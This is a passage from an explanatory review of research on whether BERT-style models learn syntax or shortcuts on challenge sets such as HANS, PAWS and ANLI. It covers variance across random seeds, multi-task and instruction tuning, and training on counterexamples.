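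The design of HANS makes the differences more visible. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each and split the variance of their accuracy into two parts. If *Cᵢ* is 1 when a model gets example *i* right and 0 otherwise, then for *N* examples

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) · [Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + 2 Σ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*)],

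where the second sum covers every pair of different examples. The first part comes from predictions that change independently of one another. The second comes from predictions that change together.

For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation on HANS was 1.51 points, but it would have been only 0.10 if the predictions had varied independently. On MNLI, the two figures were much closer, at 0.24 and 0.18. The 1,000 HANS pairs from one template have the same structure, so when a model's answer to one changes between runs, its answers to many others tend to change too. As a result, HANS scores vary between runs as much as scores on a much smaller test would, even though HANS has 30,000 examples.

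Zhou and colleagues also chose the checkpoint from each training run that was most accurate on a separate part of HANS. This raised average HANS accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% but barely reduced the standard deviation, from 1.57 to 1.51.

Differences between runs in ordinary test scores can be mostly noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, estimated how much of the variation between runs would remain if the test set were unlimited. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the remaining standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches. Chance differences between runs therefore grow outside the training distribution in image models too.

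Ordinary scores are not always this stable. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase dataset, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 points for the larger one.

A run's behavior can also depend on when training stops. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied models whose training data favored a rule based on sentence structure over one based on word order. In-distribution accuracy was steady for every seed, but outside the training distribution, some runs settled on one rule while others kept shifting between the two.

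### Straight lines between models

If different seeds lead to different low points on the loss surface, the loss should rise somewhere between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such rises between the same 100 BERT models.

Two fine-tuned models with the same architecture have matching lists of weights, so it is possible to blend them. For models A and B with weights *θ*_A and *θ*_B, the blend is

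*θ*_α = α*θ*_A + (1 − α)*θ*_B, with α between 0 and 1.

If a weight is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, it is 0.4 in the model halfway between them. Moving α from 0 to 1 traces a straight line from B to A. The models are *linearly connected* if the loss along this line never rises above the loss at its ends. If it does, there is a loss barrier between them. Juneja and colleagues measured the MNLI loss on 512 examples, at steps of 0.1 along each line.

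The height of a barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend exceeds the matching blend of the two end losses:

barrier height = max over α of [L(*θ*_α) − (αL(*θ*_A) + (1 − α)L(*θ*_B))].

This measure can miss a bump in the middle of a line that otherwise dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore measured the distance between models by the *convexity gap*, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. They then used these distances to cluster the models into two groups.

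The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the lexical overlap non-entailments, while the other 88 averaged 30.1%. The program had used only MNLI loss, so it found this difference in HANS behavior without any HANS data.

Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller group as relying on word overlap and the larger one as using syntax. Part of their evidence is that models in the smaller group tended to do better on the constituent non-entailments. They reason that a model must recognize a clause before the constituent heuristic can mislead it. If so, the larger group also follows a shortcut, but one that uses grammar.

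This account is incomplete, because a model that relied only on word overlap would also get the constituent non-entailments wrong. The groups clearly behave differently, but "overlap" and "syntax" only roughly describe the difference.

The groups also differed on MNLI itself, averaging 83.9% and 84.4%. This gap is small, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, compared with 1.9 times for the gap on lexical overlap. Some of the division may therefore reflect the models' general quality rather than their strategy.

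Juneja and colleagues also found two groups among 100 models trained on QQP, although the groups' average scores on PAWS-QQP differed by only about one point. During fine-tuning, models near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved to the better one, while those deep inside either group stayed there. These runs lasted three epochs, so they don't show whether the longer training that raised HANS scores in other experiments would move the rest of the worse group to the better one.

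RoBERTa showed no clear groups. BERT's groups largely disappeared when the researchers trained the output layer before adjusting the other weights. All runs then started the main stage of training with similar output layers, which probably led them toward the same region.

The barriers exist only along straight lines. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) conjectures that two models without a straight low-loss path between them tend to rely on different mechanisms. It also proves that a continuous low-loss path connects even these models if they have enough weights. Juneja and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between their two groups of models.

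### Where the models differ inside

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used the same 100 models to find the layers where the strategies diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst models on the lexical overlap non-entailments and *stitched* them together in pairs. A stitched model processes a sentence with the early layers of one model and passes the result to the later layers of another. If the two models represent sentences similarly at that point, the stitched model should still do well on MNLI.

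Joining a good model to a bad one barely reduced MNLI accuracy when the join was in the first three quarters of the network, but later joins reduced it significantly. Joining two good models or two bad ones barely reduced accuracy at any layer. The smaller BERT has 12 layers, so the important differences between good and bad models are in roughly the last three.

This fits the view that BERT has the grammatical information HANS requires but does not always use it. The evidence is indirect, because the early layers in every run started from the same pre-trained weights and would probably be similar whatever information they contained.

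### Chance in pre-training

A hundred fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained BERT can't show how the results would have changed if pre-training had gone differently, so Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pre-trained the smaller BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the models. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips, which helps explain why most researchers use a single published copy. Supporting a claim about BERT's design or pre-training method, rather than about one particular model, requires results from several copies.

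In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used small models and an artificial task to measure the effect of the pre-training seed on a much larger scale. They pre-trained 278 models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles among cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside the Americas, and tested it on questions that combined cities from both groups.

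The final pre-training losses differed by no more than 5%, but the best accuracy each model reached on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing the models with the lowest pre-training loss was hardly better than choosing at random. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pre-training seed, except for models of middling quality.

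They traced the difference to the models' internal representations. Training two poor models to match a good model's representations raised their accuracy on the mixed questions to 27% and 28%, while training them to match its outputs left accuracy near 7%. Transferring representations also worked in two real language models from the Pythia family, with 160 million and 410 million weights. The size of the seed effect in the city task may not carry over to BERT, but the experiment shows that models with similar pre-training loss can perform very differently after fine-tuning.

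Larger models may vary less in some respects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that when larger models were trained with different seeds, their word predictions grew more alike again late in pre-training, while those of smaller models never did. Larger models' results after fine-tuning aren't necessarily steadier, though. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation on HANS was 1.78 points for the larger BERT and 1.51 for the smaller one.

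### How many runs a comparison needs

Bhargava and colleagues report that published HANS scores for the smaller BERT with ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning with their own training program averaged 69% over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A new method that scored 65% would beat all of those published scores but fall below the average from their program.

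The 15-point gap between that program and Hugging Face's is far too large to come from seeds alone, so running more seeds would not remove this problem. Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of luck within one program, but a fair comparison also requires running the old and new methods with the same program and settings.

Suppose a researcher does this, and each method's HANS score has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. The new method is truly 5 points better. With one run of each method, the standard deviation of the difference is

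√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the better method will score lower about 12% of the time, and a method with no real advantage will appear at least 5 points better just as often.

With *n* runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 3 × √(2/*n*). A common standard is to ask for an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The usual approximation is

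*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 5² ≈ 5.6,

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% target. This suggests six runs per method. The researcher must also estimate the standard deviation from those few runs, however, and a *t*-test, which allows for this, raises the number to seven.

| Runs of each method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Chance of detecting a 5-point gain |
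|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 35% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 64% |
| 7 | 1.6 | 82% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 91% |

The number of runs needed rises quickly for smaller gains or noisier tests. Detecting a 2-point gain would take about 37 runs of each method. On the subject-object swaps, where the standard deviation was 17 points, detecting even a 5-point gain would take more than 180 runs of each.

A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic, but estimates from a few runs are uncertain, and reporting errors can make them less reliable. Tu and colleagues report the same average of 62.5% over five runs in two tables, with a standard deviation of 3.4 in one and 0.2 in the other. The larger figure is more plausible because their standard deviations for the three parts of HANS were 4.9, 4.8 and 1.2. The overall standard deviation could be 0.2 only if gains on one part almost exactly canceled losses on another.

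If a method works with any pretrained BERT, Sellam and colleagues recommend applying both the old and the new method to each of several pretrained copies and comparing the results copy by copy. An unusually good or bad copy tends to affect both scores, so much of its effect cancels out when the scores are subtracted, which can reduce the number of runs needed. Their statistical procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap, estimates how uncertain the average difference is by repeatedly drawing random samples of both the copies and the test examples.

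*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in large language models, notes that comparisons across several fine-tuning seeds are rare because each run is expensive, and it uses three seeds itself. With the spread assumed in the HANS example, comparing three runs of each method would fail to detect a real 5-point gain about two times in three.

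## Does training on related tasks help?

Tu and colleagues tried to help a model learn more from the few counterexamples a dataset already contains by using *multi-task learning*, in which a single model trains on several datasets at once. Unlike writing new counterexamples, this doesn't require knowing which shortcut the model follows.

### One model, several datasets

All the datasets share the pre-trained network, but each has its own output layer. The dataset whose task the researchers want to improve is the *target*, and the others are *auxiliary*. Training reduces the sum of the losses:

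total loss = average loss on the target + average loss on auxiliary dataset 1 + average loss on auxiliary dataset 2 + …

Each task's loss term updates that task's output layer and the shared weights. If two tasks require the same information about a sentence, such as who did what to whom, training on either can help the network represent it. The network may then need fewer examples of the target task.

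| Dataset | Pairs | Role when the target is MNLI | Role when the target is QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549,000 | Auxiliary | Auxiliary |
| MNLI | 393,000 | Target | Auxiliary |
| QQP | 364,000 | Auxiliary | Target |
| PAWS (Quora and Wikipedia) | 60,000 | Auxiliary | Test only |
| HANS | 30,000 | Test only | Auxiliary |

Each model trained on the challenge set for the other task, but not on the one for its own target task. The training mixture for MNLI therefore included many PAWS pairs in which changing the word order changes the meaning, and much of HANS tests the same thing.

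### What the mixture changed

The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Accuracy (%) | BERT, target only | BERT, mixture | RoBERTa, target only | RoBERTa, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 (0.1) | 83.7 (0.3) | 87.4 (0.2) | 86.4 (0.2) |
| HANS | 62.5 (3.4) | 68.2 (1.8) | 74.1 (0.9) | 72.8 (2.4) |
| QQP | 90.8 (0.3) | 91.3 (0.1) | 91.5 (0.2) | 91.7 (under 0.1) |
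| PAWS-QQP | 36.1 (0.8) | 45.9 (2.1) | 42.6 (1.9) | 51.7 (1.2) |
| PAWS-Wiki | 46.9 (0.3) | 52.0 (1.9) | 49.6 (1.9) | 57.7 (1.5) |

The smaller versions of both models each gained more than nine points on PAWS-QQP. The standard error of each gain is about one point, so variation between random seeds can't explain the improvement.

The HANS result for BERT is less certain. Tu and colleagues mark the 5.7-point gain as significant at the 0.1% level, but they report two different standard deviations for the single-task score, 0.2 and 3.4. That significance level fits 0.2 but not 3.4, which is more plausible. With 3.4, a *t*-test gives a *p*-value between 1% and 2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly 1.5 to 10 points. BERT probably did improve, but five runs are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

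RoBERTa did not improve on HANS. The smaller version dropped 1.3 points, about one standard error, and the larger version dropped from 77.1% to 75.7%, which is also within random variation. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa already learns enough from the counterexamples in MNLI without help from other tasks.

Accuracy on MNLI fell by 0.8 points for BERT and 1.0 for RoBERTa. These drops are small but unlikely to be chance, because MNLI scores vary so little between runs that the drops are about six and eight times their standard errors. Tu and colleagues, however, describe the mixture as not hurting in-distribution performance.

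BERT's gain on HANS came almost entirely from one of the three categories:

| HANS accuracy (%) | BERT, target only | BERT, mixture | RoBERTa, target only | RoBERTa, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Constituent | 59.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| Subsequence | 52.7 | 53.1 | 63.9 | 63.5 |

Most of MNLI's complete-overlap counterexamples belong to the lexical overlap category, so this pattern is consistent with the mixture helping BERT learn from them. PAWS could also have helped directly, because its word-swapped examples resemble that part of HANS most.

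Methods aimed at the shortcut itself can have a broader effect. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava tested six such methods on BERT. The best one raised accuracy on non-entailments from below 10% in all three categories to 55% for lexical overlap, 35% for constituents and 19% for subsequences. Overall HANS accuracy reached 65.0%, which is below the 68.2% from the task mixture, but the starting point was ten points lower.

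### Which data mattered

To find out which auxiliary data helped, Tu and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and trained BERT on the rest.

| Left out of the mixture | HANS accuracy (%), target MNLI | PAWS-QQP accuracy (%), target QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 (1.8) | 45.9 (2.1) |
| SNLI | 66.9 (1.5) | 44.2 (1.3) |
| The other task's ordinary data (QQP or MNLI) | 63.2 (3.7) | 42.3 (1.8) |
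| The other task's challenge data (PAWS or HANS) | 64.6 (3.5) | 45.3 (1.8) |

Leaving ordinary QQP data out of the training mixture lowered HANS accuracy by 5.0 points, while leaving out PAWS, a challenge dataset, lowered it by 3.6. Without QQP, BERT scored about the same on HANS as it did when trained on MNLI alone, even though PAWS was still in the mixture. These results suggest that exposure to challenge data was not the main reason the mixture helped.

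The two losses are too close to rank, because the standard error of the difference between them is over two points. PAWS is also a sixth the size of QQP, so it may have contributed more per example. The ablation suggests that ordinary paraphrase data helps, but it doesn't show that PAWS is unimportant.

Removing QQP's own 228 complete-overlap counterexamples lowered this mixture's score on PAWS-QQP by 7.7 points, far more than removing random pairs did. To test whether counterexamples in the auxiliary data also mattered, Tu and colleagues removed all 727 complete-overlap non-entailments from MNLI. The score fell by only 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for removing random pairs, and the difference is within the noise.

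The gain therefore seems to depend on counterexamples in the target data, not in the auxiliary data. Tu and colleagues conclude that related tasks help a model generalize from the counterexamples in its target data. They say that neither pre-training nor multi-task learning enables *extrapolation*, meaning success on patterns missing from that data.

The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The multi-task model trained without the 228 pairs scored 38.2%, which Tu and colleagues call only marginally better than the single-task model's 36.1%. But the single-task model had trained on those pairs. A fair comparison needs a single-task model trained without them, which would probably score lower.

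It is hard to guess how much lower the single-task model would score without the 228 pairs. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would score 28.2%. Without any complete-overlap counterexamples in the target data, the mixture would still add ten points if the single-task model fell to that level, and two points if it stayed at 36.1%. The removal test also covers only BERT and PAWS-QQP, so the claim that the same mechanism explains the gain on HANS rests on analogy.

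### More caution or more understanding

The gains on PAWS-QQP could come from answering "not a paraphrase" more often, since every multi-task score is still below the 71.8% available from always giving that answer. Suppose a model answers "not a paraphrase" on a share *f* of the pairs, chosen blindly, and "paraphrase" on the rest. Its expected accuracy, in percent, is

28.2(1 − *f*) + 71.8*f* = 28.2 + 43.6*f*.

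This model matches BERT's single-task score of 36.1% when *f* is 18%, and the multi-task score of 45.9% when *f* is 41%. The same problem affects the removal test, because all 228 removed pairs were non-paraphrases. Without them, "paraphrase" is a safer answer for any pair with complete overlap, whether or not the model understands word order.

PAWS-Wiki provides a partial check because its labels are more balanced. If the test pairs have the same proportions as the full dataset, always giving the same answer scores about 44% or 56%, depending on the answer, so blind switching gains much less. Assuming that a model changes its answers equally often on both tests, an increase in *f* large enough to explain BERT's whole gain on PAWS-QQP would add only 2.6 points on PAWS-Wiki, but BERT gained 5.1. For RoBERTa, the increase would add 2.4 points, but it gained 8.1, and its final score of 57.7%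 is slightly above that of the better constant answer. These extra gains suggest that the mixture taught the models something about word order, though not enough to make them reliable.

HANS doesn't have this problem, because its two labels are equally common. BERT's 89.5% on the lexical overlap category must therefore come from telling the two kinds of pair apart.

### One task after another

A model can also train on the related task first and the target task second. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) added this intermediate stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The clearest gain was on RTE, an NLI dataset with only about 2,500 training pairs. Training the larger BERT on MNLI first raised its RTE development accuracy from 70.0% to 83.4% (each the best of 20 runs).

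The extra stage made almost no difference when the target task already had plenty of data. BERT scored 86.2% on MNLI without it and 86.1% after training on QQP first. Tu and colleagues similarly found that their mixtures hardly changed ordinary scores on large datasets. A few hundred counterexamples inside a large dataset are a little like a small dataset, which may be why related data can help on a challenge set but not on the ordinary test.

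One intermediate task required attention to word order, training BERT to tell real sentences from copies in which two to four pairs of words had changed places. BERT's RTE accuracy fell from 70.0% to 59.6% after this training. Learning to detect scrambled sentences evidently doesn't teach BERT how word order affects meaning, at least not in a form that transfers to inference.

Phang and colleagues also compared training on two tasks in sequence with training on both together. They used GPT, an early OpenAI model, with MNLI as the related task and RTE as the target. GPT scored 54.2% on RTE without MNLI, 70.4% with training in sequence and 68.6% with joint training. The last two scores differ by about five of the 278 development pairs, so they don't show that either method is better.

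In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They trained the larger RoBERTa on each of 11 intermediate tasks and then on each of ten target tasks, with three runs per combination. Intermediate training on MNLI raised the average target score by 0.7 points, while training on QQP lowered it by 7.1. Part of the drop came from runs that failed to learn the target task at all.

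Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that some intermediate tasks make the model forget what it learned in pre-training. Target scores tended to fall along with scores on tests of detecting altered sentences, the tests most like RoBERTa's pre-training task.

The damage from QQP contrasts with the results of Tu and colleagues, who found that including QQP in the training mixture probably helped on HANS. This may be because joint training uses the target data throughout, which limits how far the shared weights can drift, while in sequential training a short second stage has to repair any harm done in the first. But the two studies used different models and tests, and neither of the sequential studies tested models on HANS, PAWS or ANLI.

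### Many tasks written as instructions

*Instruction tuning* extends multi-task learning to dozens of datasets. Researchers rewrite every example as an instruction in ordinary language, and the model answers in words, so the datasets no longer need separate output layers. This also lets researchers test the model on a kind of task it wasn't trained on.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google model of 137 billion weights on 62 datasets and called the result FLAN. For each evaluation, they fine-tuned a separate version without the relevant kind of task. Fine-tuning for the version tested on NLI used neither NLI nor paraphrase data.

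In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) trained T0, a smaller model with 11 billion weights. They also left out NLI but kept the paraphrase datasets QQP and PAWS, arguing that paraphrase is a different task because it requires entailment in both directions. A later version, T0++, used more datasets but still no NLI.

| ANLI accuracy without NLI training (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
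|---|---|---|---|
| Google model before instruction tuning | 39.6 | 39.9 | 39.3 |
| FLAN | 47.7 | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| T0's starting model | 32.9 | 32.9 | 33.8 |
| T0 | 44.7 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
| T0++ | 49.8 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| T0 with 3 billion weights | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.3 |

The FLAN scores are averages over several wordings of the instruction, and the T0 scores are medians. Chance is about 33%. FLAN's 47.0% on round 3 is slightly higher than the 44.4% that RoBERTa reached after training on all three rounds, though people wrote the round 3 examples to fool RoBERTa.

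Model size made a large difference. The T0 model with 3 billion weights stayed at chance on ANLI, and Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered performance on unfamiliar tasks in their models with 8 billion weights or fewer. They suggest that learning the training tasks may use up a small model's capacity. Webson and colleagues, however, saw gains on other tasks at 3 billion weights, which they attribute to a different pre-training method and more varied instructions.

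These gains can be consistent with the claim that multi-task learning doesn't enable extrapolation, even though FLAN had no NLI training data and so no counterexamples from that task to learn from. A model that has never seen the task may fail because it misinterprets the instruction. Instruction tuning can fix that without making the model better at interpreting the sentences.

An ablation by Wei and colleagues suggests that written instructions account for much of FLAN's gain. FLAN averaged 56.2% on five NLI datasets, three of them the ANLI rounds. The original model's scores on those datasets average 47.0%, and a version trained on the same tasks without written instructions averaged 50.5%.

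FLAN's results on PAWS-Wiki are stronger evidence of a better grasp of sentences. The version tested there had trained on no paraphrase or NLI data. When Wei and colleagues included a few solved examples with each question to show what kind of answer to give, the original model scored 53.5% and FLAN averaged 66.2%. Of the two, only FLAN beat the roughly 56% that a model would score by always answering "not a paraphrase." A T5 model fine-tuned on the task reached 91.9%, so training on other tasks closed only about a third of the gap between the original model and T5.

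## Does training on counterexamples teach the rule or only the test?

If models fail on challenge sets because their training data contains too few counterexamples, the obvious remedy is to add constructed examples to the training set, which is called *augmentation*. Researchers can generate these examples from templates or alter existing sentences, either automatically or by hand. Augmentation works very well when the test resembles the added examples, but it is harder to tell what the model has learned when the test differs from them.

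### Training on examples like the test

McCoy and colleagues generated another 30,000 pairs, none identical to a test pair, from the 30 HANS templates and added them to MNLI. After training on the mixture, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. Its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the extra pairs.

A model can score perfectly on one type of counterexample without learning any grammar. After the same augmentation, Decomposable Attention, a simpler model that ignores word order, scored 100% on the constituent non-entailments. Words such as "unless," "or" and "probably" are enough to identify those pairs. The model still scored only 26% on the lexical overlap non-entailments, and the extra data lowered its MNLI accuracy from 72.4% to 66.0%.

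For paraphrase, Zhang and colleagues added the 11,988 PAWS-QQP training pairs to QQP. BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its QQP accuracy stayed at 90.5%.

| Trained on QQP and PAWS-QQP | PAWS-QQP accuracy (%) | Area under precision-recall curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 57.6 | 52.3 |
| ESIM | 66.5 | 48.1 |
| Decomposable Attention | 67.4 | 51.1 |
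| DIIN | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 85.0 | 83.1 |

BERT and DIIN are the only models that beat the 71.8% accuracy of always answering "not a paraphrase." Their areas under the curve are also far above the 28% expected from a random ranking, so they did more than learn to answer "not a paraphrase" more often. DIIN has no pre-training and about 590,000 weights, while BERT has more than 100 million. With 12,000 relevant examples, pre-training therefore made little difference to accuracy.

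A model can improve on PAWS without using word order, as Decomposable Attention did. The two questions in each pair contain the same words, apart from small corrections by annotators, so a model that ignores word order has almost no way to compare them. Decomposable Attention's area under the curve still rose from 26% to 51% after training on PAWS. It probably learned which kinds of question keep their meaning when words are swapped. For example, swapping the cities in "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" preserves the meaning, but swapping them in a question about flights changes it. Some of the other models' improvement could come from the same clue.

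The gains also took a lot of data. With 6,000 PAWS pairs, the areas under the curve for BERT and DIIN rose from roughly 30% to 74%, and both were still rising at that point.

### Sentence patterns left out of training

BERT could have reached 100% on HANS by memorizing the templates. To test this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left a different set of six templates out of the added data and tested the model on those six.

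| BERT's accuracy on left-out templates (%) | Trained on MNLI only | Trained on MNLI and 24 other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap (does not follow) | 0 | 100 |
| Adverbs such as "probably" (does not follow) | 8 | 84 |
| Adverbs such as "certainly" (follows) | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" (does not follow) | 50 | 100 |
| Clause after a word such as "because" (follows) | 100 | 3 |
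| Conjunctions in the lexical overlap group (does not follow) | 39 | 8 |
| Passives (follows) | 100 | 0 |

The two adverb templates are the best evidence that BERT learned something general. Neither was in the added data, so BERT must have learned the difference between "certainly" and "probably" from pre-training or MNLI. Training on the other templates apparently taught it to use that knowledge.

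The 0% on passives has a different cause. The added data had no passive premises where the hypothesis follows, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors." But it still had 1,000 where the hypothesis doesn't follow, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers." McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT learned a new shortcut from these examples and answered "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

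Something similar may have happened with conjunctions, where the added data kept only pairs whose hypothesis follows from the premise. BERT's perfect score on "unless" is also misleading, since the model rejected nearly all the "because" pairs too.

After training on MNLI alone, BERT's accuracy averaged 12% across the 15 non-entailment templates. Adding data that left out the template being tested raised this average to 56%, but lowered the average across the 15 entailment templates from about 97% to 73%. Overall accuracy therefore rose by only about nine points on templates missing from the added data, compared with 45 points on templates included in it.

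McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparative sentences that Dasgupta and colleagues published in 2018. A typical pair swaps the two things being compared, so that a cat "not more nasty than" a dog becomes a dog not more nasty than the cat. HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. Training on all 30 HANS templates raised BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailments from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on the entailments stayed at 100%, so BERT had not simply become more likely to reject pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the benefit was limited to short sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

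Zhang and colleagues used PAWS to test transfer between Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. They report results for DIIN, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| DIIN's training data (area, %) | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP and PAWS-QQP | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP and both PAWS sets | 87.0 | 93.4 |

In both directions, training on PAWS pairs from the other source gave slightly more than half the improvement of training on pairs from the same source. Adding 30,397 more swapped Wikipedia pairs to PAWS-Wiki raised the PAWS-QQP result from 58.5% to 70.6%. So what DIIN learned carries over at least partly to new subject matter. But the same word-swapping program produced counterexamples for both sets, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a different kind of counterexample.

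### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) set out to distinguish two possible reasons why a model fails on HANS. The *Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis* is that BERT's pre-training has not given it the grammatical information it needs. The *Missed Connection Hypothesis*, which McCoy and colleagues had suggested earlier, is that BERT has this information but few MNLI examples show how to use it.

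The hypotheses predict different results from augmentation. If BERT has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should be enough to improve accuracy on that construction and on others. If BERT lacks the knowledge, it will need many examples of every construction, with little transfer between them.

Min and colleagues made their examples from MNLI sentences instead of HANS templates. The most successful method, *inversion*, swaps the subject and object of an MNLI hypothesis. The original sentence, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos," becomes the premise of a new pair, and the swapped version, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection," becomes its hypothesis. The pair is labeled neutral.

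The program doesn't check that the new sentence makes sense or that its label is right. It turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage." It would also label "The seller met the buyer" as neutral given "The buyer met the seller," although the first follows from the second.

Min and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI plus 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs, 15 times for each size. They compared the resulting models with the 100 BERT models from the earlier study of random seeds.

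| HANS accuracy (%) by number of added pairs | 0 | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap (does not follow) | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Relative clauses (does not follow) | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Prepositional phrases (does not follow) | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Conjunctions (does not follow) | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passives (does not follow) | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| All lexical overlap non-entailments | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
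| All lexical overlap entailments | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |

The 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, were enough for BERT to get a perfect score on subject-object swaps, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. BERT also improved greatly on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, although the program had applied only inversion. Min and colleagues conclude that the added pairs led BERT to use grammatical knowledge it already had. They contrast this with *inoculation*, in which a model improves only on the kind of example it was just trained on.

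In their control experiment, they scrambled the words of both sentences at random and assigned a random label. Accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments did not improve significantly, so training on just any strange sentences is not enough.

### What the inverted sentences did not fix

The rise from 28% to 73% overstates the improvement, because accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on the pairs where high overlap correctly predicts the label. Averaged over the two labels, accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. BERT got better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart, but it also rejected more hypotheses in general.

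Average accuracy rose little outside the lexical overlap group. On the subsequence pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to 23% for non-entailments but fell from 99% to 85% for entailments, so the average rose from 52% to 54%. On the constituent pairs, the average rose by less than two points. Accuracy on all of HANS rose from 57% to 62%.

Mixing inversions with passive sentences gave a better balance. With 405 of these pairs in its training data, BERT scored 64% on the lexical overlap non-entailments and 92% on the entailments, an average of 78%. Some of the passive pairs reorder the words without changing the meaning, which may have kept BERT from treating every reordering as a non-entailment. But this result comes from only five runs, and the larger mixed set gave different results on some parts of HANS.

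After training with 1,215 inversions, BERT answered "entailment" more often for passive pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow (87%) than for those where it does (67%). Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not have learned enough about passives in pre-training, so the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis could hold for this construction.

BERT may instead have learned a simpler rule of rejecting a hypothesis if a noun has moved to the other side of the verb. This rule gives the right answer for subject-object swaps but the wrong one for both kinds of passive. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers," but the rule wouldn't reject it because neither noun has moved across the verb. The same sentence does entail "The managers helped the senators," which the rule would reject because both nouns have moved.

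Two other patterns fit this explanation. In the relative clause and prepositional phrase examples where BERT improved, a noun also moves to the other side of the verb. For instance, "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists." Among the entailments in the lexical overlap group, accuracy fell furthest on the two constructions where nouns move this way. It fell by 33 points for passives and by 22 for pairs such as "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" and "The judges saw the athlete."

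The transfer between constructions is weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than it first appears, because one fairly shallow rule could produce much of it. That rule can't explain all the results, though. Accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary," where no noun changes position, and BERT still accepted most of the entailments that the rule would reject.

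### How many counterexamples are enough

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied this question with an artificial task so they could control every feature of the data. The model, a small network without pre-training, read ten numbers and answered 1 or 0. The correct answer depended on an intended feature, such as whether the sequence contained two identical numbers side by side. Half of the 200,000 initial training sequences had both this feature and the number 2, and the other half had neither, so the shortcut of checking for a 2 always gave the correct answer.

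The researchers then added between zero and 100,000 counterexamples of each of two types:

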